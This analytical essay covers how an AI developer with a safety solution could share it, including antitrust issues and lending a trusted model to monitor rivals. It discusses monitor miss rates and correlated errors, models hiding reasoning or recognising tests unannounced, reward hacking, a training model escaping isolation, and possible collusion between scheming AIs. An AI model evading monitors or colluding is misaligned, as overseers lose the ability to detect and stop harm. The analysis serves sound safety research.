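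Other partial solutions provide part of what a full solution needs but make no system safe by themselves. One example would be a reliable way to read an AI's motives without any way to change them. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares comparing this kind of progress to learning what happens inside atoms, which is not a plan to stop a nuclear reactor from melting down. The essay calls the comparison misleading. The comparison is fair in that atomic physics alone is not enough to run a reactor safely, but designing a safe reactor does require it. A bounded method can also be part of a full solution if developers use the models it makes safe to find a method for stronger ones.

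The remaining partial solutions only lower the odds of failure. A monitor that catches 80% of dangerous actions, for example, makes harm less likely but doesn't make any class of systems safe. AI control is a partial solution of this kind when a system has a real chance of defeating its restrictions. If the system is too weak to defeat them, AI control completely solves a smaller problem, which is how to use that system without a catastrophe.

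Yudkowsky's own standard for success is probabilistic, so he can't dismiss a measure just because it sometimes fails, only because it lowers the odds of disaster too little. How much is enough depends on the alternative. A chain of models with an 18% chance of failure would be a huge improvement if disaster was otherwise nearly certain, but a terrible gamble for anyone who could choose a halt instead.

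## What each kind of solution lets a developer offer to others

A developer that can make its own systems safe still has to decide what to do about other developers' systems. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later joined Anthropic, calls this the deployment problem. The problem is how and when to build and use powerful AI when nobody is sure how safe it is or how close others are to having it.

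Karnofsky's *nearcast based deployment problem analysis* uses the example of an imaginary company called Magma. Magma could build transformative AI within a year, and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy anything comparable. Its own system may turn out to be misaligned and cause a catastrophe if it goes ahead, but somebody less careful may cause one if it holds back.

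Until Magma has a powerful and safe system, Karnofsky wants it to concentrate on alignment, protect its models from theft and make deals with other companies that reduce the pressure to race. He also wants it to share "public goods", such as evidence about how dangerous misaligned AI is and advice on reducing the danger. Once Magma has such a system, it can use it to develop cheaper alignment methods, offer products that find and fix security holes, and help an international agency detect dangerous projects. If none of that is enough, Karnofsky thinks Magma and the agency should ask governments to suppress dangerous AI development, with credible threats of military action if necessary.

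He dislikes talk of "solving" the alignment problem because he doesn't expect that to happen at any single moment. He expects a developer to make catastrophe as unlikely as it can for particular systems in particular settings, then use those systems to work on methods for stronger ones. So Magma's first claim of success would cover a single system, and Magma might have a safe system well before it had a method anyone else could use.

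### What a developer can hand over

An explanation is the easiest thing to give. Researchers can write down a method, the evidence for it and the ways it has failed in some weeks, and sharing it with more readers takes no extra work. Adopting the method is much harder, because it requires researchers who can follow the explanation, a model to apply it to, computing power for the extra training, and tests good enough to show whether the method has worked. Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort, so whoever had the idea first keeps an advantage for a while even after explaining it.

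Software saves the adopter some of that work. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models. One AI model plays the user and simulates software tools to try to draw bad behaviour out of the model being tested, and another model scores the transcripts. An adopter needs access to all these models, money to run them, and people who can read the worst transcripts and decide what to do about them. Anthropic paid for the engineering and gave up some secrecy, since other developers can now train their models on situations like the ones Petri creates. Petri only finds faults. Training data comes closer to fixing them, though the experiment with cheese preferences suggests that two models can learn different things from the same examples.

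A developer can also let others use its safe model over the internet while keeping the weights. The adopter needs no training setup, but it can only use the model for work it is willing to show a competitor. The developer gives up computing power it could have used or sold. It also risks an adopter misusing the model or collecting its answers to train a rival.

Project Glasswing is the best-known example. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release and let selected organisations use it to look for security flaws in important software. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical commentary from 2026, the members also share sensitive technical information and good practices, and nobody else gets the model. Members can repair their software with a model they couldn't have built, but using it doesn't teach them how to build such a model safely. They are also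 exposed to its faults, including the concerning actions it sometimes took to get around obstacles.

Lending staff takes a lot of their time, but they can convey what a paper leaves out, such as the judgement that Anthropic's researchers use when they check how each trait changes a model. Bostrom lists hiring out a laboratory's employees as consultants as one form of openness. The adopter has to let the visitors see its training setup, and it needs its own staff to continue the work when they leave. For comparison, Apollo's examination of four safety claims at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two person-years. Giving five adopters that much help would take ten person-years, probably from the same few researchers who were supposed to make the developer's own next model safe.

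Finally, a developer can test the adopter's system. OpenAI and Anthropic did this for each other in the summer of 2025, each running its own internal tests on models the other had already released. The OpenAI models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and the Anthropic models were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Technology Magazine, *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*). Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models for the tests. Anthropic looked for flattery, self-preservation, whistleblowing, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*).

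PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini aligned as well as its own models or better, but saw some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. The favourable findings are fairly credible because a company has little reason to flatter its rival. OpenAI (2025) valued the companies' evaluation of each other's models because it exposed those models to new and challenging situations.

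Each company had to spend some staff time on the exercise and reveal something about its tests. Each only had to give the other access to models that were already on sale, which also limited what the other could learn. For example, the later study of o3 by Højmark and colleagues needed versions saved during a training run, which only OpenAI could supply. A developer that adopts a test also still has to fix any problems the test finds.

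### Which offers suit which solution

What is worth offering depends on where the safety comes from.

| What the developer has | What it can usefully offer | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A general method | A full explanation, with software and data | The method works on the adopter's systems too, so staff help only speeds things up |
| One aligned model | Use of the model, and tests of the adopter's system | The safety is in the trained weights, and the developer may not know which of its choices put it there |
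| AI control measures | Monitoring software, staff help, and attempts to break the adopter's restrictions | Restrictions protect only the systems they surround, so the adopter has to build and staff its own |
| A capability-bounded method | An explanation that states the validated level, with tests for early signs of failure | The method works for adopters below the limit, who need to know when they are getting close to it |
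| A setup-bound method | Staff help and tools for making new data, or the whole training setup | On a different base model, even a faithful copy of the recipe is a new experiment |

Nobody has a general method. A real solution will probably have a capability limit and depend on its training setup. The adopter would then need everything listed in the last two rows.

The tests for a capability-bounded method may be more useful to an adopter than the method itself. If the method is known to work "while expert reviewers find at least 90% of planted faults", the adopter can plant faults in its own model's code and count how many its reviewers find. If they find 70%, the method's evidence no longer covers the adopter's model. The adopter couldn't have learned this from a paper that only reported success on the developer's models.

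The most reliable way to share a setup-bound method is to share the setup itself, including the base model, the data and the rewards. But the setup is also the most valuable thing a developer owns, and an adopter that received it could build everything the developer can. The adopter could instead send its own base model to the developer, or let the developer's staff work on it in the adopter's offices, but then the adopter would be exposing its own most valuable property to a competitor.

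#### One safe model and nothing to teach

A developer may have a safe model because it was lucky, for instance if it trained ten and kept the only one that passed its tests. It can recommend that other developers do the same, and this is a method of a sort. If each training run has a 10% chance of producing a safe model, the chance of getting at least one in ten runs is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

So an adopter could pay for ten training runs and still have about one chance in three of ending up with no safe model. It also has to recognise a safe model when it gets one. If its tests pass every safe model and 5% of unsafe ones, then out of 1,000 models, all 100 safe ones pass, along with 45 of the 900 unsafe ones. A model that passes therefore has a 45/145, or 31%, chance of being unsafe. The original developer has the same problem with its own model, unless it has better evidence than the tests.

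The developer can still lend the model. This helps most when the adopter gives up building a model of its own. A company that wants an AI to write software or answer customers may not care who trained it, and each one that rents a safe model is one fewer that might train a dangerous one. A rival at the frontier will probably keep building its own models. It can use the borrowed model to review code, screen training data or do alignment research, though with research it faces Wentworth's problem of telling good work from work that only looks good. The safe model could also monitor the rival's AI systems continuously, but it would need access to them for as long as they run.

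Lending also makes the adopter dependent on the developer, whereas an adopter that has learned a method keeps it. The developer can raise the price, change the model or cut off access, and if it competes with the adopter, it might do any of these for reasons unrelated to safety.

Handing over the weights would end the adopter's dependence on the developer, but the adopter could then retrain the model. A researcher told Karnofsky that it seemed relatively easy to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and also relatively easy for someone else to train the refusals away. Sharing the weights is therefore safe only if the adopter leaves the model unchanged or knows how to retrain it safely, and an adopter with that knowledge has little need for the developer's model.

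#### Why AI control needs the adopter's own staff

A developer that has AI control without alignment can't simply lend its model to a company that wants to run it elsewhere, because the model may be hostile once nobody is restricting it. The developer also can't give away the restrictions as a finished product, because they include software, decisions about what a particular company's AI agents may access, and people who respond when something goes wrong. One company's agents may need to change a payment system while another's may need to run laboratory equipment, so the first company's list of permissions would be of little use to the second.

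The adopter first needs to know which of its systems its AI agents can reach, and to keep records of what the agents do. It then needs isolated computers for risky work, a monitor, and someone with the authority to stop an agent even when that is expensive. This can take a lot of people. If the adopter's agents take a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff have 1,000 false alarms to check. At ten minutes each, that is about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. A small company would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, and the developer's tests don't measure how well the monitor works after that change.

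A model that OpenAI was training reached the internet even after the company had rebuilt its isolation systems, although OpenAI had designed those systems and employed the people who ran them. An adopter that installs someone else's monitoring software on computers it set up for another purpose will probably make more such mistakes, at least at first.

A developer could probably help such an adopter most by providing a team that tries to break its restrictions and then helps repair them. This would test the adopter's actual setup, including its own model, staff and habits. The team would need to return whenever the model or the permissions changed much.

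### Giving away safety without giving away capability

Bostrom's 2017 paper makes the best-known case for sharing safety work. He distinguishes the control problem from what he calls the political problem, which is how to get people with powerful AI to use it for the common good, and asks how different kinds of openness affect each. He worries that publishing source code and scientific insights would make the AI race closer, because everyone would have the same algorithms. But he writes that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", at least if it doesn't spill over too much into other forms of openness.

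Part of his reasoning is that safety research may gain more from outsiders than capability research does. A developer soon finds out if its model can't write software, but it can keep believing that an unsafe model is safe because it sees contrary evidence less often. Outsiders are less likely to share the developer's wishful thinking, and they may care more about safety than about the developer's profits.

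The condition about spilling over matters. Bostrom imagines that making an AI safe takes six more months after the rest of the work is finished. A developer with a nine-month lead has time for this. But if it has published a technique that brings its rivals four months closer, its lead is only five months, and a less careful developer can overtake it before it finishes. The technique may still have been worth publishing if the rivals also use it to make their systems safe. If they use it only to make their systems more capable, the developer has lost time it needed for safety work without making its rivals' systems any safer.

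Some safety methods make models more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it also made them better products. When OpenAI tried it on language models, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A developer in 2022 could hardly have shared the method's safety benefit while withholding its commercial benefit. Other safety work is easier to share without also sharing capabilities. For instance, a list of situations in which models have misbehaved probably wouldn't help anyone build a more capable model.

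Karnofsky thinks Magma should publish information that mainly helps safety, keep its weights secret, and share information that helps with both safety and capabilities only with developers it considers cautious. He expects many cases to be mixed, because knowing how to avoid a misaligned AI overlaps with knowing how to build a powerful one. He doesn't say how Magma should decide who is cautious, which seems the hardest part. A developer will tend to judge its friends more cautious than its strongest rivals, and refusing to help careless developers does nothing to make them more careful.

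In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Karnofsky rejected the common view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would like to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, many developers race because they want to, and they may use only the parts of a shared solution that they find useful.

Sharing has another drawback, this one for the world as a whole. Bostrom notes that open development may lead different laboratories to build similar AIs with the same flaw. A shared safety method could also spread a flaw this way. If five developers each use their own method, each with an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw, there is about a 41% chance that at least one method is flawed but only a 0.001% chance that all five are. If they all use one better method with a 2% chance of a serious flaw, there is a 2% chance that all five developers have the flaw.

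| | Five separate methods | One shared method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one developer has a flawed method | 41% | 2% |
| All five have a flawed method | 0.001% | 2% |

Anyone who thinks, like Yudkowsky, that a single misaligned superintelligence would be fatal should prefer the shared method. The bottom row is more of a worry for people who expect well-behaved AIs to restrain a few bad ones. On most plausible views the shared method still looks better because it is so much more reliable, but the developers could reduce the remaining danger by each testing it independently.

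#### Secrets on both sides

Trade secrets can make a method hard to share even when it gives rivals no new abilities. To explain why its method works, a developer may have to describe its data, its rewards and its mistakes, all of which a competitor would like to know. The adopter also has to reveal details of its own training setup, because others can't fit a setup-bound method to it otherwise.

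Bostrom gives some reasons why a company might share anyway. Good researchers like to publish, so a company that lets them can hire better people. Software firms sometimes give away a product so they can sell support for it, which they are well placed to provide because they wrote it. A developer could likewise publish a safety method and charge for its staff's help. The developer may also benefit directly from sharing, because a rival's disaster would harm it along with everyone else.

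Karnofsky suggests deals that change the companies' incentives. If Magma and a rival own shares in each other, each gains when the other succeeds and loses less by sharing. They could even merge. He also has his imaginary international agency collect lessons from many companies and pass them on. A company could then describe an embarrassing failure to the agency without giving the details directly to a competitor. Both ideas require rivals to cooperate more closely than they usually do, and competition law exists partly to prevent that.

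### Competition law

The leading American developers were already cooperating to some extent in 2026. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* traces the discussions to July, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal oversight. Lehane spoke of building industry standards "with or without government support", and said they should complement mandatory federal safeguards. A common standard specifies what a developer's systems have to achieve,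 but a developer that doesn't know how to achieve it would still need one of the gifts described above.

Three days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The main evidence is that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for cooperation on a slowdown, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers object to companies slowing down by agreement, which they call substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

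Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's Lehane said the three companies needed no waiver to coordinate on safety and pointed out that airlines have long done this. In a reply quoted in the Los Angeles Times's 2026 report on the lawsuit, Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting.

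Officials mostly agree that companies can work together on safety without an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis of the dispute, collects their statements. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep out smaller ones. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any leading laboratory that has a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

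The nearest precedent is a 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity, in which the two agencies told companies that they were unlikely to get into trouble for exchanging technical information about threats and defences, as opposed to prices, output or business plans. According to Mondaq, much AI safety work fits this pattern, including exchanges about model vulnerabilities, incidents and defensive techniques. Discussions about capabilities, release dates, investment in training or the pace of development are riskier, because the companies compete on them.

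Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked them about rivals who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, which is a harder case than sharing a safety method. One expert noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the law allows agencies to weigh safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision about the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous, and the court rejected the argument. A third expert asked for "no exemption" and thought the agencies could handle the matter by letter.

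But clear guidance was missing. In December 2024, the government withdrew the agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were still working on new ones. Guidance wouldn't remove all the risk, because it limits only what the agencies do. Private parties such as the four subscribers could still sue, although a court might find the guidance persuasive. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow statutory exemption that would let AI companies exchange information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data.

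Antitrust law matters more for some ways of sharing a solution than for others. Publishing a method is probably the safest, because it requires no agreement with anyone. Testing a rival's released model resembles the technical exchanges that the agencies accept, provided the companies don't also discuss when to release the next one. Giving only selected partners access to a model is more open to challenge. *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an argument that Project Glasswing may break the law against combinations in restraint of trade, since its members get a model that their competitors can't have. That argument would be stronger if Anthropic had chosen members to hurt particular competitors rather than because their software is important, but outsiders may find it hard to tell which it did.

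A developer with a capability-bounded method would be sensible to give it only to adopters that promise to keep their models below the validated level. But such a promise is an agreement between competitors about how capable their products may be, which is close to what the subscribers are suing over. If the developer publishes the method without conditions, it avoids that problem but loses any say in whether adopters use the method above that level. A government could set the same limit by regulation, without any agreement between the companies. One of the Chamber's experts prefers regulation for a different reason, arguing that the major developers have already proven they don't have the incentives to keep the public safe.

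## Using one developer's trusted model to watch other developers' systems

A developer whose safety method works only on its own models can still help other developers by lending them a model it trusts. The model continuously reviews what their AI systems do and, when something looks dangerous, alerts people who can stop the system. The other developers don't have to retrain anything or understand what made the borrowed model safe.

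*The Case for Mixed Deployment*, an essay that recommends using several companies' models together, calls a mutual version of this "cross-lab monitoring". Each company would do its main work with its own AI and have other companies' AIs watch the activity that matters most for safety. Here, only the developer that has solved the control problem would offer its model as a monitor, because no other developer has a model that deserves the same trust.

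Adding a second company's model can lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on whether one honest model is enough to expose any plot or one misaligned model is enough to cause a disaster. If each company's model has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, using both cuts the risk from 10% to 1% in the first case and raises it to 19% in the second. According to the essay, the first case is more likely. That seems especially plausible for a monitor, which only reads and reports and so has fewer ways to do damage than an agent that acts. A monitor could still misuse what it reads, and the essay lists blackmail among the strongest arguments against mixing models.

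### What the monitor needs in order to help

The model has to actually be trustworthy. A monitor that fails to raise an alarm when it should may be worse than no monitor, because the watched developer may relax its own checks. Nobody can test a model exhaustively, as OpenAI concedes, so a company that borrows a monitor has to rely on evidence that a competitor mostly chose and produced. The company can partly protect itself by investigating alarms, since people can usually find out whether an alarm was justified. But it can't check for missed alarms in the same way unless it already knows what the monitor should have found.

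The monitor also needs expertise in the work it reviews. A model that is excellent at reviewing software may misjudge what is normal in a chemistry laboratory. The monitor needs the watched company's rules too, because they can determine whether a transfer of money is part of an agent's ordinary job or a fraud.

Even a very good monitor can't catch activity it doesn't see. According to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the company's current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running at the time. This is OpenAI's own counterfactual estimate, but if it is right, the company needed wider coverage rather than a more skilful monitor. A monitor borrowed from another developer is more prone to such gaps than a company's own, because it depends on the watched company to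 connect it to every new system.

Someone then has to act on the alarms. If they go only to the developer that solved the control problem, its staff may have no authority to stop a rival's system, while the watched company can ignore alarms that only it receives.

The success rates for these requirements multiply. Suppose 80% of dangerous actions are visible to the monitor, it flags 90% of those, and people stop 75% of the flagged actions in time. The system then prevents 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75, or 54%, of dangerous actions. Flagging every visible dangerous action would raise this only to 60%, while stopping every flagged one in time would raise it to 72%. A developer may therefore do more good by offering a slightly worse monitor and insisting on a response team than by offering only the best monitor.

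One developer's model can monitor another developer's systems only if the watched developer agrees or a government compels it. A company might agree because its customers or insurers ask for it, or because it would rather learn about a rogue agent through a competitor's model than from the news. Compulsion would need a law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes one that Dario Amodei proposed on 30 November. State agencies or licensed third parties would run mandatory tests, and evaluators would have access similar to that of the companies' employees. A licensed third party with that access could use a borrowed monitor in its tests. Companies that obeyed the rules would remain liable for harm, so they would still have a reason to want the monitoring to work. A legislature could instead protect companies that accept outside monitoring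 from some lawsuits, which would probably persuade more of them to agree but give them less reason to make sure it works.

### When the monitor falls behind

A trusted model doesn't get more capable after its developer lends it out, but the systems it watches keep improving. The games that Engels and colleagues studied suggest that oversight can weaken quickly as the capability gap grows. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a related problem when one model's answers served as the key for grading others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own and rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong. An outdated monitor may therefore miss clever misconduct and also raise alarms about good work that it can't follow, and the people who check those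 alarms will soon stop taking them seriously.

Human checking can make up for some of this, but using a model as a judge doesn't greatly reduce how much checking is needed. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the amount of reliably labelled data needed by more than half. An evaluation that would take 1,000 human-checked cases without the judge would still take at least 500 with it.

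So the solving developer has to keep offering newer trusted models. Suppose it keeps a six-month lead, finishes a new model every 12 months and takes three months to establish that each one is trustworthy. Just before each replacement, the monitor in use is 15 months old, and the newest systems it watches are about nine months ahead of it, even though the developer has kept its lead. The essay *could a company overpower nations* points out that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same gap in months becomes a much larger gap in capability.

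A careful developer is also likely to be slower. InfoCom reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next advanced model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. If Anthropic were supplying the monitor in the example, the delay would widen the gap by the same amount. A developer that stops because its method has reached its capability limit can't supply a better monitor.

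The monitor's decline can be hard to notice because missing more problems reduces the number of justified alarms, just as an improvement in the watched systems would. The two companies can tell the difference by planting faults and measuring what share the monitor finds. They could agree in advance on a minimum of, say, 90%, and that if the monitor falls short, the watched developer will limit what its newest systems may do until a replacement arrives.

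An older monitor loses its value gradually. It doesn't need to be very intelligent to notice that an agent has switched off a security alert, if the records show it. It will stop being useful much sooner for detecting subtle sabotage, such as a deliberate mistake in research.

### Whether a second monitor catches what the first one misses

Most large developers already monitor their own systems, so what they gain from a borrowed monitor depends on whether it catches what theirs misses. Suppose each of the two monitors misses 10% of dangerous cases, and people investigate whenever either of them raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, both miss a case 10% × 10%, or 1%, of the time. If their errors tend to coincide, the chance is higher. With p₁ and p₂ for the two miss rates and ρ for the correlation between the errors, it is

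P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each monitor has a 10% miss rate and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Adding the borrowed monitor therefore cuts the miss rate from 10% to 5.5%. It would cut the rate to 1% if the misses were independent.

Bostrom warned in 2017 that similar AIs may share a flaw, and this applies to a monitor and the system it watches. He thought AIs from one developer may be more alike, and so more likely to fail together, than AIs from several. That favours an outside monitor over a company's own model. But the advantage shrinks if the watched developer has copied the training behind the trusted model, or trained its own system on that model's answers. A developer that has solved the control problem is therefore better placed to provide an independent monitor if it can't export its method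 than if it has already given it to everyone. Bostrom added that even a variety of AIs wouldn't necessarily act in humans' interests, just as the existence of many competing humans did little for other hominid species.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similarity affects AI judges. Their measure of similarity is the amount by which two models agree beyond chance, as a share of the most they could:

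similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two monitors each catch 90% of cases and their errors are independent, they would agree on 82% of cases by chance, because both would catch 81% and both would miss 1%. If both instead miss 5.5%, they agree on 91%. That is 9 points above chance, out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. For models that choose among several answers, the measure also accounts for which wrong answers they tend to give and how confident they are.

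Nine judge models then marked other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a more capable Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A trusted model may therefore be too lenient with systems that resemble it, including its own developer's.

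Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, even when the models come from different developers. The study used multiple-choice questions and can't show what causes the trend. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, regardless of developer. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

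The most relevant figures for a borrowed monitor come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were asked to pick the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Allowing for question difficulty hardly changed the result. In a larger group of leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between Google's Gemini models. Between leading models and small open-weight ones, the average correlation was only 0.07.

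The table applies these correlations to a company whose own monitor misses 10% of dangerous cases. The miss rates are invented.

| Monitor it adds | That monitor's misses | Correlation | Cases both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An equally good one with independent errors | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| A weaker open-weight model | 30% | 0.07 | 4.0% |
| An equally good one, as in the example | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
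| A leading model from another company | 10% | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| A copy of its own monitor | 10% | 1 | 10.0% |

A monitor that misses three times as many cases as another can still be the more useful one to add if it misses different cases. It will probably also raise more false alarms, which the table doesn't include. A group of judges with more varied errors isn't always more accurate when it votes. On one dataset, the three leading models reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, while a mixed group of 11 reached 91.5%. On a dataset about response safety, the mixed group scored 71.3% and the three leading models scored 68.0%.

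Adding many monitors of the same kind achieves little. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how two short texts relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. With an average error correlation of 0.391, nine judges are worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent ones, and at that correlation no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, where independent judges would almost never have been wrong. On one of the datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by more than six percentage points.

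In all these experiments, models graded answers rather than looking for misconduct by AI agents, so the correlation between real monitors could be higher or lower than 0.5. A watched company can measure the correlation for its own pair of monitors by giving both the same 1,000 dangerous cases with known answers. If each misses 100, about 10 shared misses would suggest independence and about 55 would suggest a correlation of 0.5. This test is a better guide than who developed the models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that the number of companies or model families in a group may overstate how different the models are. The test is least informative about rare and serious misconduct, because there are few real examples to build it from.

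Collusion between AIs would be a more serious failure than overlapping blind spots. A commenter on *the case for mixed deployment* asked what would happen if scheming AIs from different companies had similar aims and colluded. The trusted model won't take part if its developer is right to trust it, but if the developer is wrong, the low correlation it measured on ordinary mistakes would offer no protection.

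### Looking inside another company's model

A monitor that reads only what a system writes and does may soon miss too much. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, therefore considers it more urgent to build monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

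One tool of this kind turns a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two copies of the model they want to study, one to describe a snapshot of the model's activity in words and the other to rebuild the snapshot from those words alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt snapshot is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about it. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't mention it. Training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a plausible one can still be wrong.

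A monitor borrowed from another developer can conveniently use a tool that describes the watched model's internal activity in text. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that trained researchers had to interpret the complicated output of the company's earlier tools, but another model can read a text description by itself. However, the tool begins as copies of the watched model, so building it requires that model's weights, which few companies would give to a competitor.

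Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published their training code, so the watched company could build the tool itself and send the monitor only the descriptions. The company would not have to share its weights, but the monitor would depend on a tool that the company had made, perhaps badly. The company would also have to rebuild the tool for each new model.

A specialist firm could instead do the monitoring inside the watched company. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators, will use its interpretability software there mainly to monitor and debug training runs, according to Zvi. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes detectors that pick up an internal signal in real time when a model cheats for reward. Such a firm doesn't sell a competing model, so a developer has less reason to fear showing it the weights.

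Outsiders may also find unfamiliar models easier to interpret than people expected. Zvi's *I Can See Everything* discusses a claim by Goodfire's Nick Cammarata that most neurons in large language models have one main function, partly based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Some people at OpenAI saw it as a historic breakthrough, while several interpretability researchers thought it was merely good. Zvi thinks the work is important but doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon. Qwen3-32B has open weights, so Goodfire could study it without Alibaba's permission. Outsiders would still need the owner's cooperation to study a closed model's neurons, however easy they are to interpret.

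### Who should run the monitor

A monitor with enough access to be useful also has access to what the watched company most wants to hide, such as its code, training methods and plans for the next model. If the monitor runs on the solving developer's computers, the watched company has to send these secrets to a competitor, and both companies also have to worry about competition law. If it runs on the watched company's computers, the solving developer has to hand over the weights of its trusted model, which the watched company could then copy or retrain.

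Monitoring also gives the watching company power over its rivals. The company could learn from their research or delay a product with a doubtful alarm, even without meaning to. Somebody has to decide how suspicious an action must look before the monitor raises an alarm, and a company will find it easier to be strict about a competitor's systems than about its own.

This power grows with the lead of the developer that solved the control problem. If one company's AI becomes vastly more capable than everyone else's, other companies' models may be too weak to check it. *could a company overpower nations* warns that people might then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". Lending the model out as a monitor would also put it inside every other developer, so a hidden flaw or a hidden loyalty to its maker would affect all of them at once.

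A neutral body could remove some of these problems by running the trusted model on its own computers. The model's developer would supply the weights and the other companies would supply their records, without either side seeing the other's secrets. The body would set one threshold for everyone, including the trusted model's developer, whose systems need watching too. It would also need the authority to require a response to an alarm.

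Such a body would be expensive, and thieves and foreign governments would try hard to break in because it would hold the whole industry's secrets. A government agency might lack the technical staff, and a private auditor paid by the companies might hesitate to upset them. Licensing several private auditors under public supervision, in line with Amodei's proposal for testing, could reduce both problems, but secrets could leak from each additional auditor.

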